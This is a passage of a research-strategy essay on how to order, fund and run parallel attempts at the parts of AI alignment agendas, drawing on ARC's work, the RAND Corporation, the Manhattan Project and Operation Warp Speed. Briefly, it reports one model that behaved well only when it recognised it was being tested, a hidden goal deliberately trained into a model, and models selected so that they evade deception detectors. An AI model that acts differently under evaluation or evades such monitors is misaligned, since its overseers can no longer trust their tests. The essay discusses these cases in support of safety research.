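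In his first reply, Hilton listed regularities among the objections that worried him most, but said that ARC's short-term goal was more limited: a formal framework for heuristic arguments that it could convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi strongly suspected that even this would require solving something like the problem of regularities, at least if the method was to explain a diverse range of networks doing simple algorithmic tasks. After more thought, Hilton largely agreed that ARC couldn't avoid the problem. He still didn't think it looked harder than formalising explanations, and he expected it to become much more concrete once ARC had a notion of explanation to work with, so it seemed easier to formalise explanations first. But he had moved towards Matolcsi's view, and thought it was worth working on both in parallel to some extent.

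Suppose, for illustration, that each problem takes 4 researcher-years, that the work on explanations has a 0.5 chance of success, and that having explanations would halve the work needed to deal with regularities. If the second problem is attempted only when the first is solved, starting with explanations takes an expected 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 researcher-years. Starting with regularities takes an expected 4 plus 4 times their chance of success, which is less than 5 only if that chance is below 0.25. So even someone who thinks the work on regularities is more likely to fail should sometimes leave it until second. Matolcsi's order is right if he is very pessimistic about regularities, or if explanations wouldn't make them much easier to deal with.

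ARC's 2026 change of plan strengthened the case for its order of work. Since ARC now allows no brute facts inside purely computational systems, it can try to explain those systems before settling how to treat data from the outside world. The researcher who explained the change wrote that ARC was "really focusing on the hard part of the problem" and could test its ideas about regularities fairly quickly once it could explain networks in computational settings.

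If he is also right that a failure on regularities would probably come with a failure in those settings, the two problems share a cause, and work on those settings already partly tests whether regularities can be handled. The simple rule isn't exact in such cases. *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations* (2026) gives the engineering equivalent, in which components from the same supplier or batch tend to be defective together. Ünlüyurt reports that the ordering problem is computationally hard in general when results depend on each other, although a known algorithm keeps the average testing cost within four times the minimum. A later part's priority depends on its chance of failing after the earlier parts have succeeded. On the ARC researcher's view, that chance is low for regularities, so they can wait.

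However, the executive director's estimates suggest that much of the risk lies outside finding explanations. If there is a 0.4 chance that finding explanations is tractable and a 0.1 chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time, ARC would still miss those goals three times in four when finding explanations is tractable. Some of that risk is running out of time, which early experiments can't remove. But some of it probably comes from real data and from defining good behaviour, so a modest amount of early work on those problems seems worthwhile, and Hilton's compromise looks better than either strict order.

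### What a failed attempt proves

In research, a failed attempt often means only that one team's approach didn't work, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as the end of the agenda. Steinhardt says that someone who tries a broad idea and fails has typically tested perhaps 0.1% of the ways of carrying it out. He rules out an approach only when he has a solid argument that it can't work, not because he is pessimistic or has lost motivation.

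Nicholas Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a researcher who doesn't know how hard a problem is. The researcher can spend resources to think of new approaches, some valid and some flawed. A flawed approach never succeeds. A valid one eventually does, but more slowly if the problem is hard. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas a researcher who knew the difficulty would never go back to an abandoned approach.

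Suppose that each approach has a 0.5 chance of being valid and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year of work on a valid approach succeeds with probability 0.8 if the problem is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. After a year of failure, the chance that the first approach is valid falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If a year on a second approach also fails, the chance that the first is valid rises to 0.36. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, in which case the first approach could have failed even though it was valid. So if two teams failed at C, that would be partly a reason to let the first team try again.

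Allowing more attempts can change the best order of the parts. Grieshop's thesis describes a version of Mitten's rule that Miller developed for army training, where recruits could retake each test a limited number of times. This version divides the chance of failing every permitted attempt by the expected cost of those attempts. If a team may try C three times, with a 0.2 chance of success each time, the chance of failing all three is 0.512 and the expected effort is 9.76 researcher-years. C's ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the best order becomes B, A, C. If the 0.2 instead reflects only doubt about whether C has a solution, further attempts don't help and C stays second.

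Giving up wrongly can also lose more than early testing saves. Suppose the quarter-year test of C rejects a quarter of the cases in which C would have succeeded. The test still reduces the expected research effort from 4.1 to about 2.5 researcher-years, a saving of about 1.6, but the chance that the whole agenda succeeds falls from 0.09 to 0.0675. If reaching the goal is worth 100 researcher-years, the expected loss is 2.25 researcher-years, so the funder would be better off without the test. If the goal is worth 1,000, the expected loss is 22.5. Wei, Coolen and colleagues study tests that can be wrong in either direction in *Sequential testing of k-out-of-n systems with imperfect tests*, and one remedy in Ünlüyurt's review is to keep testing until the result reaches a chosen level of confidence.

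This is a serious objection to "fail fast" for alignment, where people who work on these agendas usually think success would be worth far more than the researchers' time. It applies more to quick verdicts than to quick tests. A disappointing early result on C is a good reason to delay spending on A and B while someone checks whether C is hopeless. The Foghorn team also had a target price and a date for reaching it, so it didn't have to decide afterward what counted as failure. ARC could set a similar target by naming some small trained networks that its methods should explain by a certain date. Missing the target would be evidence that finding good explanations is infeasible in the time available, though it wouldn't prove that they don't exist.

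### Easy parts and deadlines

Solving an easy part can also reduce the work needed on a hard one, by providing tools or by teaching the team something about the subject. In the running example, A should move ahead of C if solving it would cut the work on C from 4 researcher-years to less than about 3.56. A good piece of software or a clearer definition could easily achieve that 11% reduction. B would still come first. Steinhardt notes a drawback of building tools early: people understand better what they need after they have worked on the problem for a while. If a part would be useful even if the agenda failed, that is another reason to do it early.

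The rule also ignores calendar time. If one researcher works on each part, doing B, C and A in turn takes 7 years when everything succeeds. Starting all three at once takes 4 years. Even if work stops at the first failure, this uses 5.7 researcher-years on average, compared with 4.1 for doing the parts in turn. Anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years would probably accept the extra 1.6 researcher-years to finish three years sooner.

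Commercial research faces the same trade-off. Planners have typically prepared schedules only for the case in which everything works, according to *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail*. *Ordonnancement de projets avec échec des activités*, a talk based on that paper (Leus and De Reyck, 2008), describes a drug project with an estimated 16.2% chance of success, in which each month of delay reduced the payoff by 1%. Doing one activity at a time gave the project an expected value of about £10 million. Starting each activity as late as possible without delaying the finish raised this to about £13 million. The best schedule overlapped some activities and held others back until earlier results were in, which raised the expected value to about £16 million.

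## The view that parts are worth having even if the whole fails

When one part of an alignment agenda fails, the remaining parts are often still useful, so the failure alone isn't a reason to stop working on them. Even if nobody ever writes an adequate world model of a city, people can use the proof tools built for guaranteed safe AI to show that a compression library returns the original file. People who hold this view accept that an agenda may need every part to reach its goal, but they think it can be useful even if it never does.

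### Adding the parts' own value

Let V be the value of reaching the goal, P the odds of the whole, and sᵢ the standalone value of part i. If researchers attempt every part, the agenda is worth

V × P + s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ.

Suppose again that the goal is worth 100 researcher-years, and that A, B and C are each worth 2 when solved, whatever happens to the others. The goal contributes 0.09 × 100 = 9, and the separate uses of the parts add 2 × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 3.2. The agenda is therefore worth 12.2 researcher-years and takes 7. If reaching the goal would make the separate uses redundant, the total is lower by 0.09 × 6 = 0.54.

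A team that works in the order B, C, A and stops at the first failure collects only 1.38 of the 3.2. B contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. The team reaches C only half the time, so C contributes 0.2. It reaches A, the part most likely to produce something useful, only one time in ten, so A contributes 0.18.

But A would take 1 researcher-year and has an expected standalone value of 1.8, so it is worth attempting even after B or C has failed. The team should therefore attempt A in any case, and it may as well start there, because if A failed, the team could skip B and C.

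| Plan | Expected value | Expected cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt all three regardless | 12.20 | 7.0 | 5.20 |
| B, C, A, stopping at the first failure | 10.38 | 4.1 | 6.28 |
| A, B, C, stopping at the first failure | 11.88 | 4.6 | 7.28 |

Working from easiest to hardest is now the best order, though it was a poor one when only the goal counted. The team can still rank parts by dividing the chance of failure by the cost if it first subtracts each part's expected standalone value from its cost. The adjusted costs are −0.8 for A, 1 for B and 3.6 for C, and a part with a negative adjusted cost goes first. A would go first at any standalone value above 0.75 per part.

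If C turns out to be impossible, A is still worth attempting, but B isn't, because its expected value of 1 is less than its cost of 2. A part is then worth attempting only if its standalone value exceeds its cost divided by its chance of success, which is about 1.1 for A, 4 for B and 20 for C. Counting standalone value therefore strengthens the case for easy parts most, and researchers already have career reasons to prefer those.

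### What a part can leave behind

A solved part may be a tool that people can use immediately, such as a proof checker, or a result that another agenda can adopt. For example, a formal definition of a good explanation would interest researchers who study networks for different reasons. Both kinds of value depend on solving the part, as the formula assumes.

A failed search for explanations could also help other people by revealing exactly which assumption breaks, so that they know what not to attempt. They would learn much less from a failure that nobody could explain. If the same obstacle would block other attempts to interpret networks, as ARC expects, a precise account of it might save several teams' time.

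An attempt also trains the people who make it. They learn whether or not it succeeds, so the formula should subtract this benefit from the researcher-years the part takes, not multiply it by the part's chance of success. If each researcher-year on C teaches skills worth a tenth of a researcher-year, C effectively takes 3.6 researcher-years instead of 4. But almost any demanding project would teach the same people something, so the formula should count only what they learn from C beyond what they would have learned elsewhere.

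### What ARC's researchers hope to keep

In a 2025 exchange in the comments on Matolcsi's critique of ARC, Hilton, speaking for himself, wrote that the best case for ARC's research rests on an intermediate goal, the formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC was aiming for in the short term. He thought such a framework would quite likely be useful for something, for essentially the same reason that people expect a complete account of a network's workings to be useful. Low probability estimation and anomaly detection would then be proofs of concept, which ARC could revise. He didn't rest the case on the full plan that Matolcsi was criticising, or on the chance of useful discoveries along the way, though he admitted that this chance was part of his motivation.

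The intermediate goal needs fewer parts than scalable alignment, but it probably needs more than one. Matolcsi asked for an example of such a framework that would have many applications without dealing with empirical regularities. Hilton and his colleagues came up with only one candidate, estimating the probability of a rare event when both the inputs and the catastrophe have formal definitions. They didn't find it especially compelling, partly because the network would still have learned from real data.

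The formula overstates the framework's value if the framework is useful only when someone also solves the problem of regularities. Suppose each of the two problems has an independent 0.5 chance of being solved, and the framework is worth 2 if both are. The framework then adds 0.5 to the agenda's expected value, but the formula gives 1.

Matolcsi was much more pessimistic about the full plan, but he thought there was a decent chance that the research would produce some useful empirical technique. His precedent was the *sparse autoencoder*, which came out of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. It represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry will be meaningful to a person.

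He didn't think this justified ARC's work by itself. Pursuing a plan that is very unlikely to succeed, in the hope of a by-product, seemed to him somewhat useful but suboptimal. He believed that ARC's staff agreed, and that they would do something else with their careers if they shared his pessimism. He thought that if the plan failed, people should judge ARC's results by the standards of ordinary interpretability research, and shouldn't penalize ARC for having had a specific plan for solving alignment, which most of that research lacks.

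### Estimating rare outputs in language models

One of ARC's experiments is easy to judge in that way, because it compared an idea from the agenda with ordinary alternatives. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish words, and drew each token (a word or a piece of one) independently. The task was to estimate how often a model would give a particular token the highest probability of coming next.

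For each model and kind of text, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs (2³²) to find each token's true frequency. They then chose up to 256 tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model (2¹⁶). With so few runs, random sampling usually never produces the target token, so it can't distinguish a rare token from an extremely rare one.

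Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the method inspired by heuristic explanations, uses samples of the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token. It splits each sample into two pieces, one along a direction that matters especially for the target token and one containing everything else. It makes the two pieces uncorrelated and then assumes they are fully independent, so any first piece can be combined with any second piece. About 65,000 samples give over 4 billion combinations, and the estimate is the fraction of those combinations that would produce the target token.

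Two rival methods search for inputs that trigger the target token and then correct for how unlikely those inputs are. This amounts to *red-teaming*, or deliberately looking for inputs that make a system misbehave. As a simple baseline, Wu and Hilton also fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Their measure of error is zero for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for one ten times too high and about 6.7 for one ten times too low.

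| Average error | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to random sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, treating each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, allowing for interactions between tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD beat random sampling but did worse than both kinds of search on all three models. Its error was 32% lower than the constant guess's on the smallest model but only 18% lower on the largest, where the better search's error was 44% lower. Three small models can't establish a trend, but ARC would have wanted QLD's advantage over the constant guess to grow with model size. Many more samples helped only up to a point, and QLD still did worse than the searches. Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption was the limit, which at least gives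 a reason for the failure.

They remain interested in methods like QLD because a search works only if it can find an input that triggers the bad output, which is hopeless if the model computes a cryptographic hash function. They also note that training a model to lower a search-based estimate is essentially adversarial training, which developers already do. An estimate that doesn't need such inputs could be a new way to make bad outputs rarer.

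Both arguments are about what a better method might do on harder problems. Someone who only wanted accurate estimates for the models in the study would have used a search. The setting was also artificial, since a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

ARC moved on to random networks, where its later estimators did much better against sampling. Parulekar and Liu, two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, returned to the original problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). They object that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies, which nobody would have in practice. Without an adjustment, the searches often return zero for the rarest tokens.

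Parulekar and Liu's method also works on internal activity, but it approaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the samples that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, their method beats the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count for much more, QLD can do better because it tends to overestimate.

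ARC's study has therefore had some standalone value, since researchers outside ARC have adopted its problem and improved on its methods. They mainly kept the question, the test conditions and the idea of working on internal activity. They replaced the independence assumption, which was the part that came from heuristic explanations. This is modest evidence that the agenda produces things other people want, and weaker evidence that they want heuristic explanations.

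### Complete or partial understanding

Interpretability researchers are having a similar argument about their whole field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, announced that it had given up on near-complete reverse engineering. The team now looks for problems that matter for safety and judges methods on *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

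Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour, although Google DeepMind's team doesn't think it did. The experiment didn't require an understanding of the whole model, which the researchers were far from having.

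Sparse autoencoders, Matolcsi's example of a valuable by-product, have had a mixed record. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them and improved the standard measures of quality, but couldn't say what the improvements meant. The team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In the Sonnet case, sparse autoencoders didn't beat the simple direction. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The DeepMind team cut back its work on them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

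Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his ambitions by July 2025. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin's account of an interview that month, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to get by, if other techniques fill the gaps. This assumes that the value of understanding a model rises fairly steadily with the amount understood. That seems right when the goal is to find out why a model makes a certain kind of mistake, but it is more doubtful when a model hides its intentions, because the missing concepts may be the important ones.

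Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal within days, speaking for himself rather than OpenAI. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argues that deep understanding can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same outward behavior, such as whether or not a model is scheming. He says it should also be more likely to apply to future systems, or at least to give people warning before a safety method stops working.

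Gao also thinks that progress is measurable. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the new circuits come from models that the team trained to be easier to interpret. Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, and that complete understanding may be impossible.

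A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. He added that even a confident answer to one question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would change it. He saw little reason to keep calling the goal ambitious if it is only to answer questions more reliably than simpler methods do. Another commenter gave a reason to keep seeking deeper understanding. When developers select models using a partial signal, such as a deception detector, they encourage models whose internal workings evade it. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and would let developers correct the cause of the problem.

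In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* gave researchers on the ambitious side a set of small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, to use as test cases. ARC doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding them, and expects that understanding a few hundred parameters will have to become pretty easy before anyone can fully understand a model with billions. If ARC's own methods fail, other people can still use the collection to measure how far they are from full understanding. ARC could also choose networks from it when setting itself a deadline.

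On the tasks people can test now, the evidence favours partial understanding. Most of the case for complete understanding depends on the claim that deeper understanding will carry over better to future systems, which nobody can test yet. Google DeepMind's team doesn't want everyone to abandon the goal of complete understanding. It sees reverse engineering as one bet among several, and wants people to judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

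### Value claimed after a failure

The main objection to counting standalone value is that people can always find some after the plan fails. A team will look for other uses for what it has built, and the more it considers, the more likely one is to look promising by chance. If each of twenty uses independently has a 5% chance of looking good when it isn't, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

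ARC's record is better than this objection suggests. ARC stated in its 2024 overview that its method for rare outputs hadn't beaten red-teaming, and Hilton described his intermediate goal while the plan was still under way. But hardly any result could refute the claim that a framework is "useful for something". That claim becomes testable only when somebody says what the framework would be useful for and what people would otherwise use.

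A reasonable way to estimate a part's standalone value is to ask how much a funder would have paid for that use alone, given the best alternative. Suppose that A produces a tool worth 2 researcher-years, but an existing tool already provides 1.7 of that. A's standalone value is then 0.3. If existing tools also provide 85% of the standalone value of B and C, the parts' own contribution to the agenda falls from 3.2 to 0.48, and the best order goes back to B, C, A. The standalone value doesn't have to justify the part by itself, since the chance of reaching the goal also counts in the part's favor.

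QLD fails this check as a way to estimate the probabilities of rare tokens, because search estimated them better. The problem Wu and Hilton defined does somewhat better, since Parulekar and Liu chose to work on it. Sparse autoencoders pass as a way to discover unexpected features of a model but fail as a way to steer it. Proof tools pass easily, but mathematicians and software companies already pay for them, so a safety funder should count only what its own money adds. The check matters most when a plan changes after the money is committed, as ARIA's plan for Safeguarded AI did.

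Skills are harder to assess. Google DeepMind's team has found that the skills its researchers learned from reverse engineering transfer well to other safety problems, but they might have learned as much or more by working on those problems from the start.

Some very good science would also have failed the check. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. When Hilton remarked that interpretability had rarely beaten simple baselines at practical tasks, Vaintrob replied that by that standard Darwin would have earned no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. Vaintrob would instead ask whether the research has made non-obvious, falsifiable predictions about networks.

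That is a fair standard for basic research, and Google DeepMind's team accepts such predictions as proxy tasks. But almost any serious attempt to understand neural networks could bring unforeseeable benefits. This possibility is a reason to fund basic research in general, and it favours a particular agenda only if there is reason to expect more such benefits from it than from the best alternative.

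## The view that each hard part should have several competing routes

If the parts of an agenda are useful on their own, less is lost when the agenda fails, but part C is no easier to solve. A funder who wants the agenda to reach its goal could pay several teams to attempt C in different ways. The agenda would still need A, B and C, but it would no longer depend on a single attempt at C.

If each of k attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

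1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A second team raises C's chance from 0.2 to 0.36, and a third raises it to 0.49. Each extra team adds less than the one before, because another team is more likely to have solved the problem already.

| Part that gets a second team | Part's chance | Odds of the whole | Rise per extra researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.09 | – |
| A | 0.9 → 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.135 | 0.0225 |
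| C | 0.2 → 0.36 | 0.162 | 0.018 |

A second team on C raises the odds most, but a second team on B raises them most per researcher-year. Once B has its second team, adding one to C becomes the better choice. It raises the odds from 0.135 to 0.243, a gain of 0.027 per researcher-year, because C is worth more when B is more likely to succeed.

The second team could also wait to see whether the first one fails. For A, the easy part, this would make the second attempt unnecessary nine times in ten. For C, the hard part, it would do so only one time in five, and waiting could delay the agenda by four years. So a backup plan is enough for A, but it is better to attempt C in parallel unless the second team would learn a lot from watching the first one fail.

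### Copying the parts or copying the agenda

Suppose a funder can afford 14 researcher-years, twice what the three attempts take. Putting two teams on every part gives a probability of success of 0.99 × 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.267. Funding two separate copies of the whole agenda, each with its own A, B and C, gives 1 − 0.91² = 0.172.

The difference comes from cases where one copy solves A and B and the other solves C, so they reach the goal only if they share their results. Sharing can't lower the odds, since any copy that succeeds alone would also succeed with sharing. The gap grows with the budget. With 28 researcher-years, four separate copies have a 0.31 chance that at least one succeeds, while two teams on A, three on B and five on C have a 0.58 chance of solving all three.

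All of this assumes that solutions from different teams work together. If solutions to B and C work together only when the same team produced both, while any solution to A works with them, the chance of success with 14 researcher-years falls to 0.99 × 0.19 = 0.188, and most of the advantage over separate copies disappears.

### Nelson's argument for parallel development

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, argued that duplicated development work isn't necessarily waste. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) works through a simple example from Richard Nelson's 1961 version of the argument. The Air Force wants a new fighter but doesn't know which design is best. A prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 0.4 chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another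 $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, finish one of the good ones, if any, and drop the rest.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
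| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the extra $10 million makes the Air Force less likely to end up with an expensive design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three is best.

The saving depends on dropping the losing designs early. Finishing two designs instead of one would cost $180 million on average. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel work in the early stages of a project, when nobody knows which alternative is best and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. He wanted managers to drop alternatives as their estimates improved. RAND's summary of the work, published under the same title, adds the condition that early work can substantially reduce the uncertainty. If a prototype revealed nothing about the finished aircraft, the Air Force would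 have no basis for choosing between designs.

Scherer objects that Nelson compared only routes that start at the same time. The Air Force could build one prototype, finish it if it is good, and otherwise start another, up to a limit of three. That costs $80.4 million on average, less than any parallel plan, but takes 65.7 months. On these figures, building two prototypes at once is better than building up to three in turn only if each month of delay costs more than about $0.5 million.

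Scherer's own calculations support mixing the two approaches. In one case, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the planner wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period and, as long as none has succeeded, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the next five. This schedule allows for up to 60 projects but starts only about 23 on average.

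Every design in Nelson's example eventually produces a fighter, so parallel work there only saves time and money. In alignment, all the routes may fail. Scherer also studied projects that can fail outright, and found that more routes are worth paying for when success is more valuable and when each route is less likely to work. Both conditions seem to hold for the hard parts of alignment agendas, which is a good argument for trying several routes if the other conditions hold too.

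### The atomic bomb

Nelson's historical example was the Manhattan Project. An atomic bomb needed both fissile material and a design that would detonate it, and the project's leaders pursued several routes to each. In May 1942 they had five ways of producing the material, each expected to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the work, argued that if they dropped any of the five they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The ranking of the routes kept changing. Centrifuges were one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the leaders cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942. Four routes continued into production.

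Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, describes how the Los Alamos laboratory gave priority to a bomb design in which a gun would fire one piece of fissile material into another. The laboratory expected the gun to work with either uranium or plutonium. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides. In April 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor reached the laboratory. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, and by July the scientists were sure that a plutonium gun would fizzle before it could explode. That left the project with no design that could use its plutonium, and it did not have enough enriched uranium for the gun.

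Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, moved most of its resources to implosion within two weeks. The implosion bomb worked in a test on 16 July 1945, with a force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. In August the United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

The crisis also shows that some parts are not interchangeable, since a working gun design was no help with plutonium. The methods of enriching uranium, in contrast, worked well together. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion, which the project's leaders had earlier rejected, to enrich uranium slightly before it went into the other plants. By 1945, three methods that had started as competitors or been rejected formed a single production line. Lenfle explains that this was possible because every plant produced the same substance at a different level of enrichment,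 so engineers could connect the plants without redesigning them.

Oppenheimer was also careful when he stopped a losing route. When he ended the work on purifying plutonium for the gun, he kept the people and equipment needed for it for another month, in case the measurements were wrong.

One famous success can't show that parallel routes are usually worthwhile, particularly when the project had almost unlimited money. Lenfle thinks its leaders would probably have done more basic research first if they had had more time. But the backup helped in this case, because the implosion group had already made important findings when the laboratory suddenly needed them. Starting from nothing in July 1944 would surely have taken longer.

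### Vaccines on different platforms

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, formally began on 15 May 2020. Moncef Slaoui, its chief adviser, says in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that the team decided on the first day to use four vaccine technologies, or *platforms*, with two vaccines on each. A second vaccine on the same platform protects against one company's mistakes or delays, but not against a flaw in the platform, which both vaccines would share.

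Suppose, with invented numbers, that each platform has a 0.5 chance of being sound, and that a vaccine on a sound platform has a 0.5 chance of success. Eight vaccines on one platform have a 0.50 chance of producing at least one success. Two vaccines on each of four platforms have a 0.85 chance, although each vaccine is equally likely to succeed in both cases.

The programme supported six vaccines on three platforms and spent more than $10 billion on them, according to HSToday. Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, reports that by February 2021 the contracts for vaccines and treatments exceeded $31 billion, two vaccines with nearly 95% efficacy had emergency authorisation, and more than 75 million doses had reached their destinations. GAO, the US government's audit office, estimates that developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or longer.

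Both of those vaccines, from Pfizer and Moderna, used mRNA. Two mRNA vaccines would have been enough to get that far, but nobody knew this in May 2020, and if mRNA had failed, both would probably have failed.

The programme needed factories, supplies and distribution as well as a vaccine, and it paid companies to prepare for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Some of that money was likely to go to failures, but the early preparation allowed deliveries to begin within 24 hours of authorisation. An alignment funder in a hurry could accept the same risk by paying for A and B while several teams are still working on C.

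### What carries over to alignment

The Manhattan Project employed several Nobel laureates and much of American industry. Far fewer people are qualified to work on heuristic explanations or on world models for guaranteed safe AI, so a second team on C may be less experienced than the first. If the second team's chance of success is 0.1 instead of 0.2, adding it raises the whole agenda's chance from 0.09 to only 0.126. The gain is 0.009 per researcher-year, no better than from a second attempt at the nearly routine part A. If the second team has to be moved from B and nobody replaces it there, the agenda's chance falls to zero.

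Extra teams may also choose the same route. *The simple economics of research portfolios* points out that a scientific problem and many of the possible strategies for attacking it are public knowledge. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that uncertainty can justify some duplication, but that competing firms may duplicate too much. A funder can reduce duplication by assigning different routes to different teams, as Warp Speed did with its platforms.

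It is less clear that alignment teams could exchange their solutions. In guaranteed safe AI, a specification has to refer to things that the world model represents. A limit on the load of a power line makes sense in a model built from power-flow equations, but somebody would have to translate it for a learned simulator that has no variable for load. Proofs are easier to share, because any team that writes them in Lean can use the same checker. ARC's estimator needs explanations in a particular form, so a method that finds them in one form may be useless to a team whose estimator needs another. Someone planning rival routes for ARC should probably treat defining an explanation and searching for one as a single part, and have each team attempt both. Funders could instead fix a common format at the start, but this might exclude the only route that works.

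Different routes may also rest on the same assumption and fail together, as ARC expects of attempts to interpret networks. Suppose C has a 0.4 chance of having any feasible solution, and each team has a 0.5 chance of finding a solution if there is one. One team still has a 0.2 chance of success. Two teams have a 0.3 chance, instead of the 0.36 they would have if independent, and adding more teams can't raise it above 0.4. If both teams fail, the chance that a solution exists falls to 0.14, so a third team has only a 0.07 chance of success. A funder should therefore prefer a route that would still work if ARC's central assumption were false, even if that route looks somewhat less promising on its own.

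The biggest difference is probably that most hard parts of alignment agendas have no common measure of success. Warp Speed's companies agreed on common endpoints for trials of 30,000 to 50,000 people, so their vaccines could be compared.

Suppose each route to C has a 0.2 chance of success, and one failed route in ten looks like a success. If a funder pays for one route, the chance of adopting a false solution is 0.08. If the funder pays for ten independent routes and picks at random among those that look successful, the chance of adopting a genuine solution is 0.69, but the chance of adopting a false one is 0.27. Those odds would be acceptable for a fighter aircraft, because flying it would reveal a bad design. A false solution to an alignment problem could lead people to deploy a dangerous system they would otherwise have kept back. It may therefore be worth paying for a better test before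 paying for more routes.

### AI agents as extra teams

AI research agents could remove the shortage of researchers, at least for some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. A separate check rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

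For all ten kinds, the top-scoring method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, against $150 an hour for the human researchers in the study. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than one person for eight hours. The 28 human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten kinds, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

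The comparison overstates the agents' lead, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so some of the lead is luck. On three of the seven kinds, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. The study is much better evidence that agents can make many useful attempts for little money than that they have better ideas than people.

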